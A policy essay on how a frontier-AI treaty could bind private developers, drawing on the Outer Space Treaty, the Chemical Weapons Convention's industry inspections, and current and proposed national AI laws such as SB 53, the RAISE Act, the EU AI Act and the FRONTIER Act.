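A treaty can restrict a state's own conduct and also require it to control companies in its jurisdiction. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, provides that each party "shall not develop" artificial superintelligence and "shall prohibit and prevent" its development within its jurisdiction. Article I of the agreement described in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* bars states from developing superintelligence and from permitting others in their jurisdiction to work towards it. Both texts place these duties on states, which must then regulate companies. Neither "prevent" nor "not permit" clearly settles whether a state that made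 every reasonable effort would be in breach if a company succeeded in secret. Because the Srebrenica judgment treated the duty to prevent genocide as a duty to use all reasonably available means, a drafter who wants a duty of result should state it explicitly.

### The space treaty's answer

The national activities clause comes from Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The Soviet Union wanted to ban private space activity and proposed in 1962 that space activities be carried out "solely and exclusively by states". The United States wanted to allow companies and proposed that states bear responsibility for launches and pay for the damage they caused. Under the compromise, companies could operate in space and governments would be responsible for what they did.

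According to Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025), by the law professor Jack Wright Nelson, the American delegate accepted the Soviet draft of the article after one small change, from "non-governmental bodies corporate" to "non-governmental entities". Two Soviet lawyers later explained that letting companies into space was a country's internal affair, but that international cooperation should take place between states, not between states and businessmen.

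Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of non-governmental entities, and for ensuring that these activities conform to the treaty. It also requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of non-governmental activities by the appropriate state.

Most space lawyers think the first of these provisions changes the rule on attribution. The legal scholar Bin Cheng argued that it would otherwise be pointless, because states already answered for private conduct that they directed or controlled. Cheng concluded that "national activities" include nearly everything a state has legal authority to control, and state practice favours this view. The Canadian diplomat Curtis Schmeichel instead reads the phrase as activities of the nation, which would leave the ordinary rules of attribution in place. Schmeichel argues that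 a treaty of basic principles is unlikely to make such a large change without saying so.

Nelson argues that the choice between Cheng's and Schmeichel's readings makes little practical difference, because even on Schmeichel's a state may not authorise what the treaty forbids and must supervise well enough to detect violations. This is convincing for Nelson's example, weapons tests on the Moon. It is less convincing when a company hides a violation from a competent inspector, because the state would then be in breach on Cheng's reading but probably not on Schmeichel's.

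An AI treaty should avoid the phrase "national activities" if its parties want to answer for what companies do. The 1979 Moon Agreement is a better model because it expressly refers to non-governmental entities under a state's jurisdiction, though few states have joined it.

Attribution could also give companies more influence over the law. The legal scholar M.J. Durkee, quoted on Völkerrechtsblog, argues that when a space company publicly asserts a legal rule and acts on it, its government's silence can count as acceptance. If Castell announced that the AI treaty allowed it to publish weights and Norland said nothing, Castell's view could become evidence of what the treaty meant.

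### Licences, and an American objection

The duty to authorise and supervise led many countries to license space companies. Montgomery (2018), in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, reports that Britain and France require regulation of all space activities and that 24 other countries had passed space laws of some kind. The United States regulated one type of activity at a time. The Federal Communications Commission licenses satellite transmissions, the Commerce Department licenses photography of Earth from space, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries. When Montgomery wrote, Congress had given no agency general authority over what companies do in orbit.

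The FAA tried to fill the gap when it reviewed the cargo on rockets. In 1999 it drafted a letter to a company planning a nuclear-powered space tug, saying that no government agency would supervise the craft in orbit, so the FAA would not license its launch. In 2016 the agency approved a lunar lander from Moon Express, reasoning that its ability to enforce the promises in the company's application satisfied Article VI.

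Montgomery argues that the FAA may not use Article VI in this way, because the article is not self-executing. A self-executing treaty provision operates as domestic law as soon as the treaty takes effect, while any other provision needs an act of the legislature first. The argument runs as follows:

1. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a promise in the UN Charter to comply with ICJ judgments was not enforceable federal law, and that the president could not make it so by memorandum.
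2. The court looked mainly at the text, and language about future action points towards a need for legislation. Article VI states that private activities "shall require" authorisation.
3. The article leaves "authorization", "continuing supervision" and "activities" undefined. Choosing what to regulate, and how, is a policy decision for Congress.
4. The chief American negotiator told the Senate that only the provisions he had identified were self-executing, and he never identified Article VI as one of them.

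Montgomery concludes that American companies may operate in space without authorisation unless Congress has required it.

Paul Dembling, NASA's general counsel when the Outer Space Treaty was negotiated, wrote in 1967 that the treaty obligation in Article VI would prohibit strictly private, unregulated activity in space. A 2016 White House report said that existing rules gave no clear way to meet the Article VI obligations for new kinds of activity. Both statements concern what the United States owes other countries. Montgomery expressly leaves that question aside, so they do not refute her point about domestic law.

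The FAA has a better argument, because Congress gave it power to stop a launch that would jeopardise a foreign policy interest if the cargo needs no other licence, and complying with a treaty could be such an interest. In *Medellín* the president had no comparable statute. Montgomery replies that most cargo already needs a communications licence, which puts it outside this power. He adds that when Congress extended the FAA's power to re-entry, it stressed that the agency was not to regulate activity in orbit.

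Her argument that a company has no domestic duty until a domestic law imposes one is strong. Her further claim that Congress may leave some activities unregulated without breaching the treaty is weaker, because Article VI refers to "the activities of non-governmental entities" without exempting any.

The obligation still holds under international law, but that should give foreign governments little reassurance. The Supreme Court accepted in *Medellín* that the United States had an international duty to review the prisoner's conviction, and Texas executed him later that year. An AI treaty with the United States would need an implementing statute, and a recipient state should ask to see it before accepting limits of its own.

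### The invented case under each clause

Suppose the treaty between Norland and Sorava fixes the price at $40 million a year and applies the same model clause to all its promises. Castell itself can break only Norland's law.

| Event | Own conduct clause | Measures clause | National activities clause, on Cheng's reading | Reparation if Norland is in breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castell publishes restricted weights | No breach | Breach if Norland regulated carelessly | Breach | Money for proven harm |
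| Castell raises the price to $400 million | No breach | Breach if Norland took no reasonable steps to hold the price | Breach | $360 million for each year Sorava pays the new price |
| Castell ends the service by its own choice | No breach | Breach if Norland took no reasonable steps to keep it running | Breach | Restored service, or the extra cost of a substitute |
| Norland orders Castell to end the service | Breach | Breach | Breach | The same, unless the treaty excuses the order |

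A state in breach must stop the violation and make full reparation. The Articles list restitution, which restores the earlier situation, then compensation, and then satisfaction, such as an apology. Norland cannot excuse itself by saying that its parliament never passed the necessary law.

Reparation works worst for the upload, because restitution is impossible once the weights are public. If criminals used the model to attack Soravan hospitals, Sorava could claim the cost of the attack, but it would struggle to value the AI industry it agreed not to build. Under the measures clause, it would also have to show that better regulation would have prevented the upload. Its most useful remedy may be a countermeasure, which means temporarily suspending one of its own obligations, such as the limit on training, to press Norland to comply. A countermeasure must be proportionate, and Sorava may take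 one only if Norland is in breach, so it would have no such right under the own conduct clause.

For the price, Norland could reasonably accept a duty of result and set aside funds to meet it.

If Castell stops the service and a substitute costs $100 million a year, the national activities clause would entitle Sorava to the $60 million difference, plus its losses while it switched. A tribunal would take years to award this. If Norland ordered Castell to stop, the order would be Norland's own act, because a state organ gave it. To justify the order on national security grounds, Norland would need either an exception in the treaty or a case of necessity, which requires that the order was the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger.

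For restraint, Sorava should therefore ask for a measures clause that names the licences, inspections and security standards Norland must have in place before Castell trains a restricted model, because compensation after a leak is worth little. For delivery, it could ask Norland simply to promise that it "shall supply" the service at the agreed price. Any failure to supply would then be Norland's own breach, and Sorava would not have to prove that Castell's decision was an act of the state.

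## How the chemical weapons treaty reaches private factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) applies a measures clause on a large scale. It took effect in April 1997 and bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors compliance. Arias (2025), then its director-general, reports in *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever* that it has 193 member states and that more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons have been destroyed.

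The treaty covers factories because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent for inks and dyes that can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Banning it would hurt ink makers, but if it were left unregulated, a state could hide a weapons programme in a dye works. The CWC therefore counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is held for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose.

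### From Article VII to the factory gate

Article VII of the CWC requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state itself to do. The state must back this with criminal law that also covers its citizens abroad. It must also set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW. Britain's is in its energy department, and a minister must report to Parliament each year on declarations, inspections and licensing, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

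Three lists, called schedules, determine how closely a government must watch a chemical. Negotiators sorted chemicals into these schedules by toxicity, past use in war and commercial usefulness, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by India's National Authority (NACWC). The treaty also covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because these plants could switch to making weapons.

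| Category | Example | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 grams, for research or medicine | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many solvents and drug ingredients | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

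Suppose a private plant makes 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year. The duty reaches it as follows:

1. National law requires the company to report its output to the government, because it makes more than 1 tonne.
2. The government combines the company's figures with those of other plants and sends them to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. It also sends a forecast for the following year.
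3. The OPCW may select the plant for inspection, because it makes more than 10 tonnes. It gives the government at least 48 hours' notice.
4. Inspectors spend up to 96 hours at the plant. They compare records with equipment and stocks, and may take samples to check for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.
5. The inspectors report to the OPCW and the government. If the company has broken the law, its own government prosecutes or fines it, since the OPCW has no power to punish a company.

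Governments have declared roughly 5,000 inspectable industrial sites in recent years, most of which make only unlisted chemicals. According to India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement to the OPCW's members, inspectors normally carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic, with 210 planned for 2026 and 241 for 2027. At 210 a year, they would need about 24 years to visit every site once, though they visit the riskier ones far more often.

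The treaty also lets one state demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state may not refuse, but it can use "managed access", for example by covering equipment or letting inspectors enter only rooms they pick at random. In the treaty's first 25 years no state requested a challenge inspection, partly because a failed accusation would embarrass the accuser.

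National law is the weakest part of this system. The OPCW tracks which states have passed the necessary laws, but its report relies on governments' own responses (OPCW, 2025). A state can also pass these laws without anyone checking the factories.

### How the United States carried it out

The Senate approved the CWC on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Initial declarations were due 30 days after it took effect, but American companies had no legal duty to report because the treaty could not bind them without a domestic law. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued detailed rules in December 1999. Companies filed their first declarations in spring 2000, nearly three years after the deadline. In the meantime, OPCW inspectors were visiting factories in other countries.

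The American constitution restricts searches of private property, so the act requires the government to ask for the owner's consent first. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials must obtain an administrative warrant from a judge. They have to show that the plant is subject to inspection and that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure, but they do not need evidence of wrongdoing. For a challenge inspection without consent, the Senate required a criminal warrant, which needs probable cause, and a foreign government's suspicion might not meet that standard.

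The act also protects trade secrets. Unless the treaty requires it, inspectors may not examine prices, research, patents, personnel files or most sales data. Confidential business information is exempt from public records requests, and an official who deliberately leaks it can go to prison. If an OPCW inspector leaks a company's secrets, the company can sue the US government instead of the OPCW, which has legal immunity.

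Two other restrictions weaken the inspections:

- **Samples:** The Senate barred the government from letting any sample taken in the United States go to a foreign laboratory, so other countries must rely on analysis done on American soil.
- **Refusal:** The act lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security. A president who used this power against a challenge inspection would put the United States in breach of the treaty, and arms control specialists warned that other governments would copy the exception.

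An AI home state would want the same exceptions, and a frontier laboratory with military contracts would be an obvious place to use them. A recipient state should therefore read the exceptions in the implementing law as closely as it reads the treaty.

### Bond v. United States

The act's criminal provision copies the treaty's broad definition of a chemical weapon. The Supreme Court considered how far that provision reached in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend. She put irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times, and the friend suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and she received a six-year sentence.

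All nine justices voted to reverse the conviction, but for different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, held that the act did not cover Bond's conduct. Ordinary local crime is normally a matter for the states, and unless Congress clearly said so, the court would not assume that it meant to take over that role. The other three thought that the act plainly covered Bond and was unconstitutional as applied to her.

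*Bond* poses little threat to a law licensing frontier AI companies, because they sell nationally and abroad and so fall within Congress's power over commerce. The risk is greater for a statute that makes it a crime for "any person" to develop a dangerous capability. A court might read such a statute narrowly to exclude a student who modifies open weights at home. Congress could reduce this risk by stating explicitly which private activity the law covers.

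### Why chemical companies supported the treaty

Chemical companies helped design these rules. Their experts advised negotiators on the schedules and on protecting confidential information, and some companies opened plants for trial inspections. In 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra where governments and industry representatives discussed the treaty.

The companies had several reasons to help. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s after buying materials and equipment from Western firms, which damaged the industry's reputation. A treaty was likely anyway, and rules that manufacturers helped write would cost less than rules written by diplomats alone. Almost no company wanted to sell nerve agents, so the ban itself cost them very little.

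Trade gave American companies a further reason to support the treaty. The treaty limits trade in Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals, according to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). Since April 2000, members have been barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and they need assurances about end use before exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries. Hungary had become the 65th state to ratify in October 1996, so the treaty would take effect six months later with or without the United States. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, warned that staying out could put as much as $600 million in yearly sales at risk.

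That was about 1% of the industry's exports of roughly $60 billion, so trade losses cannot be the whole explanation. Industry support was not enough by itself either. The association backed the treaty in 1996, but the treaty's supporters still withdrew it from a Senate vote they expected to lose. The Senate approved it the next year by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds, after attaching 28 conditions.

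Still, industry support was probably necessary. Senators who opposed the treaty argued that it would burden business and expose trade secrets, but they were less convincing when the businesses concerned disagreed. By contrast, American drug companies opposed routine inspections under a proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected the protocol in 2001. Industry opposition was not the only cause, because the government also doubted that inspections would catch cheats.

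AI companies might support a treaty that applied equally to their competitors, because each would worry less about falling behind if it was careful. But the treaty would limit their main product, whereas the CWC restricted weapons that chemical companies did not sell. A trade ban could add pressure only if member countries bought enough AI, or supplied enough chips, to make exclusion expensive. A treaty that started without both the United States and China would probably lack that buying power or chip supply.

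### Replacing schedules, thresholds and samples

Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, has joined the call for international rules on AI. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, he and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, argue that the world has governed risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026). Robinson had already called for "binding, globally agreed regulations" after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, in a statement published by The Elders, a group of former leaders. She said voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries were not enough.

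A binding AI treaty would need schedules, which could list dangerous capabilities such as designing a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack without human help. But a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it, whereas a chemist can identify sarin from its structure before making any. Norland would therefore need a trigger that Castell could check in advance. The usual candidate is the amount of computation used in training, which California's AI law already uses as a threshold. Castell would declare every training run above the threshold, then test the finished model to see which schedule it belonged in.

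A computation threshold would go out of date quickly. Suppose an AI treaty set it at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer could match the capability of a run at the original threshold with 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, an eighth as many, and would not have to declare the run. Chemical thresholds last longer because making a tonne of mustard gas still takes about as much thiodiglycol as it did in 1997.

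Even chemical lists have been slow to change. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the OPCW's members agreed to add the Novichok family to Schedule 1. The change, the first since the treaty began, took effect in June 2020. Novichok weapons were already illegal, because the CWC bans any toxic chemical held for use as a weapon, but they had been left out of routine declarations because they were not listed. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations. An AI treaty should therefore pair a general ban with lists that a technical body can amend within weeks.

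Sampling is harder to replace. A chemical test can show whether a sample contains a substance above the level an instrument can detect. An inspector can prove that a model has a dangerous capability by getting it to complete a dangerous task, but a failed attempt does not prove that the capability is absent, because the inspector may have asked badly or the model may only need a little more training.

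A secret training run may also leave no physical trace in the chips once it ends. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the weights during training. Inspectors could then check the developer's account by comparing it with these records and rerunning small parts of the training. This would work only for chips the inspectors knew about, so they would also need to track chip sales and look for undeclared data centres.

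Suppliers could help find hidden customers. In December 2026 the OPCW launched guidelines on how chemical sellers should check buyers and spot suspicious orders, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026). The guidelines are only indicative. An AI treaty could require companies that rent out computing power to make similar checks, which would reach developers too small or secretive to appear on a list of frontier laboratories.

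### Fewer sites, but more valuable secrets

AI inspections would be easier because there are few frontier developers. Inspectors could work permanently at every major laboratory instead of visiting about 4% of sites a year. They would also need steady funding. The OPCW's budget for 2026 and 2027 has no increase in cash terms, and *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) called for more support. In October, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported that the United States had stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons. A levy on frontier developers would protect an AI inspectorate from some cuts of this kind, but it would also make the inspectorate dependent on the companies it inspected.

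Protecting secrets would be a much bigger problem than in chemical inspections, because stolen model weights are worth far more than a stolen chemical sample. Inspectors should therefore test models on the company's own computers and take away only the results. Norland could follow the American act and let Castell sue the government for leaks. It could also reject particular inspectors in advance, as CWC members can.

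AI's military value is another obstacle. Erath notes that chemical weapons are generally seen as having little military utility, so most governments gave up something they hardly wanted. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. This is a good reason to expect more cheating and national security exceptions under an AI treaty than under the CWC. It is a weaker argument against all limits, because governments could still agree to restrict a few capabilities that threaten them all.

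The chemical treaty offers much less help with delivery. In Article XI, members agree to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and information for peaceful purposes, which is close to the wording of Article IV of the NPT. The article sets no price or quantity and doesn't require any company to sell. The restrictions on trade with non-members give countries a practical reason to join, since membership removes a legal barrier to buying. An AI treaty could likewise reserve hosted access for members, but Sorava would still need a supplier willing to serve it at a price it could afford.

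## What national law on frontier AI can promise abroad

The chemical weapons treaty binds a factory only through the law of the country where the factory stands, and a treaty on frontier AI would work the same way. No country that is home to a frontier AI company yet has a law that could back everything Norland promised Sorava. Three American states make AI companies publish safety plans and report accidents, and the EU also makes them reduce risks. The US Congress has bills before it but has not passed a law.

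### How a licence would work

Suppose Norland bans anyone from training or releasing a frontier model without permission. Castell would go through these stages:

1. The law applies to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI development, and to anyone who plans a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.
2. Castell applies for a training licence 90 days before the run. It declares how much computation it will use, where the computers are and who will have access to the weights.
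3. The regulator reviews the evidence. There is no model to test yet, so it can judge only Castell's security, its record and its plans for testing.
4. The regulator grants the licence with conditions, such as pausing for tests at set points during training.
5. Inspectors compare Castell's computing records with its declaration, and Castell reports thefts and accidents.
6. Castell tests the finished model and applies for permission to release it. The regulator can allow internal use only, hosted access, or publication of the weights.
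7. If Castell breaks a condition, or the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the regulator suspends the licence. Castell must stop at once and can appeal afterwards.

A body outside Norland could hold the power to suspend. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development above a computing threshold. Sorava might trust such a network more than Norland's regulator, but Norland's police and courts would still have to enforce any pause the network ordered.

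Four licence conditions match the promises in the treaty.

| Condition on Castell | What Norland could promise Sorava | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect restricted weights to a stated standard | Regular inspections and prompt notice of any theft | One successful theft is permanent |
| Stay below a training limit | No larger run in any data centre Norland knows about | Better methods get more out of the same computation |
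| Do not publish restricted weights | Prosecution of anyone who does | Punishment comes after the upload |
| Serve recipient states on stated terms | Fines on Castell if it stops, paid over to Sorava | Suspending the licence would itself end the service |

The security condition is the easiest to promise, because Norland can name the standard and let Sorava see the inspection results. A training limit would be new, because the thresholds in today's laws trigger paperwork and tests. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's duties begin.

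Delivery fits national frontier AI law least well. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that existing thresholds set what developers must do as capability rises but barely address who may obtain that capability. A licence can include a duty to serve, though. When Britain auctioned 4G radio spectrum in 2013, one licence required its holder, Telefónica, to provide indoor coverage to 98% of the population by the end of 2017. Telefónica accepted because the spectrum was worth more than the duty cost. Castell would probably find a duty to serve one small country worth accepting too, but a duty to serve fifty much less so. Norland's parliament would also have to authorise the condition expressly, since deciding who gets cheap hospital software is normally outside a safety regulator's remit.

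### Licensing the company or the model

A law can attach its duties to a model or to the company that makes it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) favours the company. It criticises computing thresholds, which treat training computation as a stand-in for danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Models of this type also perform better when they use more computation to answer a question, and a threshold on training computation doesn't count this.

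The total computation used to train a model is also hard to count. A developer might use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy, and lawyers could argue about whether either computation counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a threshold, which would cover perhaps five to ten American firms. The regulator could then examine the whole business, including what a disgruntled employee might steal.

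Security depends on the company rather than on any one model, so it makes sense to license companies that spend above a threshold. But a treaty also has to cover anyone who makes a dangerous model for little money, and a spending threshold would miss a small laboratory that modified someone else's open weights. Decisions to publish weights are also made one model at a time. Norland therefore needs both a company licence for security and a separate permission for each release.

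### The American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

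The part of SB 53 that would interest a foreign government requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a company pledged in its framework never to release the weights of a model able to help make a biological weapon, California could fine it for releasing them. But the company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so Sorava would be relying on a promise that the company can change.

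New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It requires similar frameworks and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor had that ban removed in negotiations over the final law.

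The maximum fine for a first violation of RAISE is $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, and it is trivial for Anthropic after its record share sale. The fine for a later violation can reach $3 million, and the bad publicity might cost more than either fine. But no company would give up a valuable release to avoid paying $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups it with the California and New York laws because all three rely on frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. If Sorava could see an audit report, it would have better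 evidence than a company's own account.

None of these states can promise anything to Sorava directly. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires the consent of Congress for any other agreement with a foreign power. The federal government could cite SB 53 in a treaty, but California could then repeal the law, and the United States would be responsible for any resulting breach. California's example may matter more than its legal power. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues expect how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance around the world.

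### The EU's stronger penalties

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission can also restrict the sale of a model in the EU or have the model withdrawn.

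This gives the EU real leverage, but few frontier developers are based there. The EU cannot stop an American company from training a model in Texas, even if it bars that model from the European market. The act also defines systemic risk by a model's effect on the EU market, so harm only to Sorava might not count.

Article 78(5) is more promising, because it lets EU regulators share confidential information with foreign regulators. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses this as a channel to American officials, and other countries could use it once they had a confidentiality arrangement with the EU. But regulators can share only what they receive, and OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The institute suggests this may be partly because the definition of a reportable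 incident is unclear.

### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft Great American AI Act that proposed fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have blocked state laws on frontier models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After heavy criticism of that clause, the two representatives introduced a narrower bill in July.

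The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to the licensing system that Norland would need, but it licenses the auditors and not the developers. It sorts developers into three tiers:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a frontier developer and has basic reporting duties.
- A large frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor every year.
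- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A licensed verification organisation must assess whether its precautions are adequate.

A verifier has to prove its independence from the AI industry. It loses its licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless it warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning. This gives verifiers a good reason to be strict.

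According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would do more to back a promise of restraint than anything else in existing or proposed American law, because the government could use it before a model causes harm.

Several details would worry Sorava. A developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests to leave the lowest tier, so one that spent $10 billion on a model but sold nothing would stay there. The bill counts precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but leaves open whether a benefit in Ohio can outweigh a risk in Sorava. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the US government. The regulator may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although dangerous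 capabilities will come to require fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Anthropic's own draft, which Politico published in October, is weaker. It would let the government block a model only for an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department's view or the evaluators' and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them, though it calls the draft's provisions on company security good. Anthropic has promised to revise the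 draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Court review helps a recipient state by making it harder to order a cutoff for purely political reasons. But Norland's promise of restraint depends on an order taking effect within hours, and a contested hearing could last weeks.

| Law or bill | Status | Who has the main duties | Most useful part for a recipient state |
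|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Fines for breaking a published framework |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect January 2027 | The same revenue group | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Yearly audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | In force | Providers of models with systemic risk | Large fines and shared information |
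| FRONTIER Act | In House committee | Developers in the top two tiers | Emergency suspension |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Frontier developers | Security rules |

Congress may not pass any of this soon. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January must start again in the next one.

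The executive branch has created something like a licensing system without a statute. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, tells security agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model falls under a voluntary framework. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the government used the framework within weeks to shape the release of two powerful models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that officials reportedly finished the framework in August and did not publish it. The order shows that Washington can restrain its companies when it wants to, but a recipient state cannot hold it to unpublished rules.

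### Stopping the publication of weights

None of these American laws and bills forbids a company from publishing its weights. The duty to protect weights in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act covers only weights that are still secret, so it addresses theft and carelessness but not deliberate release. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment, but the developer would not need permission. British law has a similar gap. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a House of Commons committee report, lists stronger safeguards for irreversible release and a power to stop dangerous AI among the things Britain lacks.

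The law has to apply before a company publishes a model's weights. As *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out, once weights are public there is no longer a company in which to place a supervisor. Even a limited release can lead to this. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a publicly downloadable copy online.

In the United States, a ban would also face a constitutional challenge. In the 1990s the government treated publishing encryption software online as an export and required a licence for it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals court panel held that source code was protected speech and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the question remained open.

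Weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's code was, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas and nobody can read a trillion numbers. Still, researchers study weights, and a court could reasonably find that publishing them is scientific communication. A law would have the best chance of being upheld if it applied only to models that had shown listed dangerous capabilities, gave officials a short deadline and allowed a quick appeal. Washington could promise to enact such a law, but not that the Supreme Court would uphold it.

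### What China could promise

Since 2023, China has required companies to file with the Cyberspace Administration and pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment mostly covers politics and content. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the service must answer at least 90% of a sample of them acceptably.

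Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* describes China's system for reviewing AI models as easily adaptable to safety. Reviewers could add questions about pathogens to the existing ones about the Communist Party, but the 2023 rules exempt developers who don't serve the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a model and use it internally without a review, and could argue that publishing weights for foreigners is also exempt.

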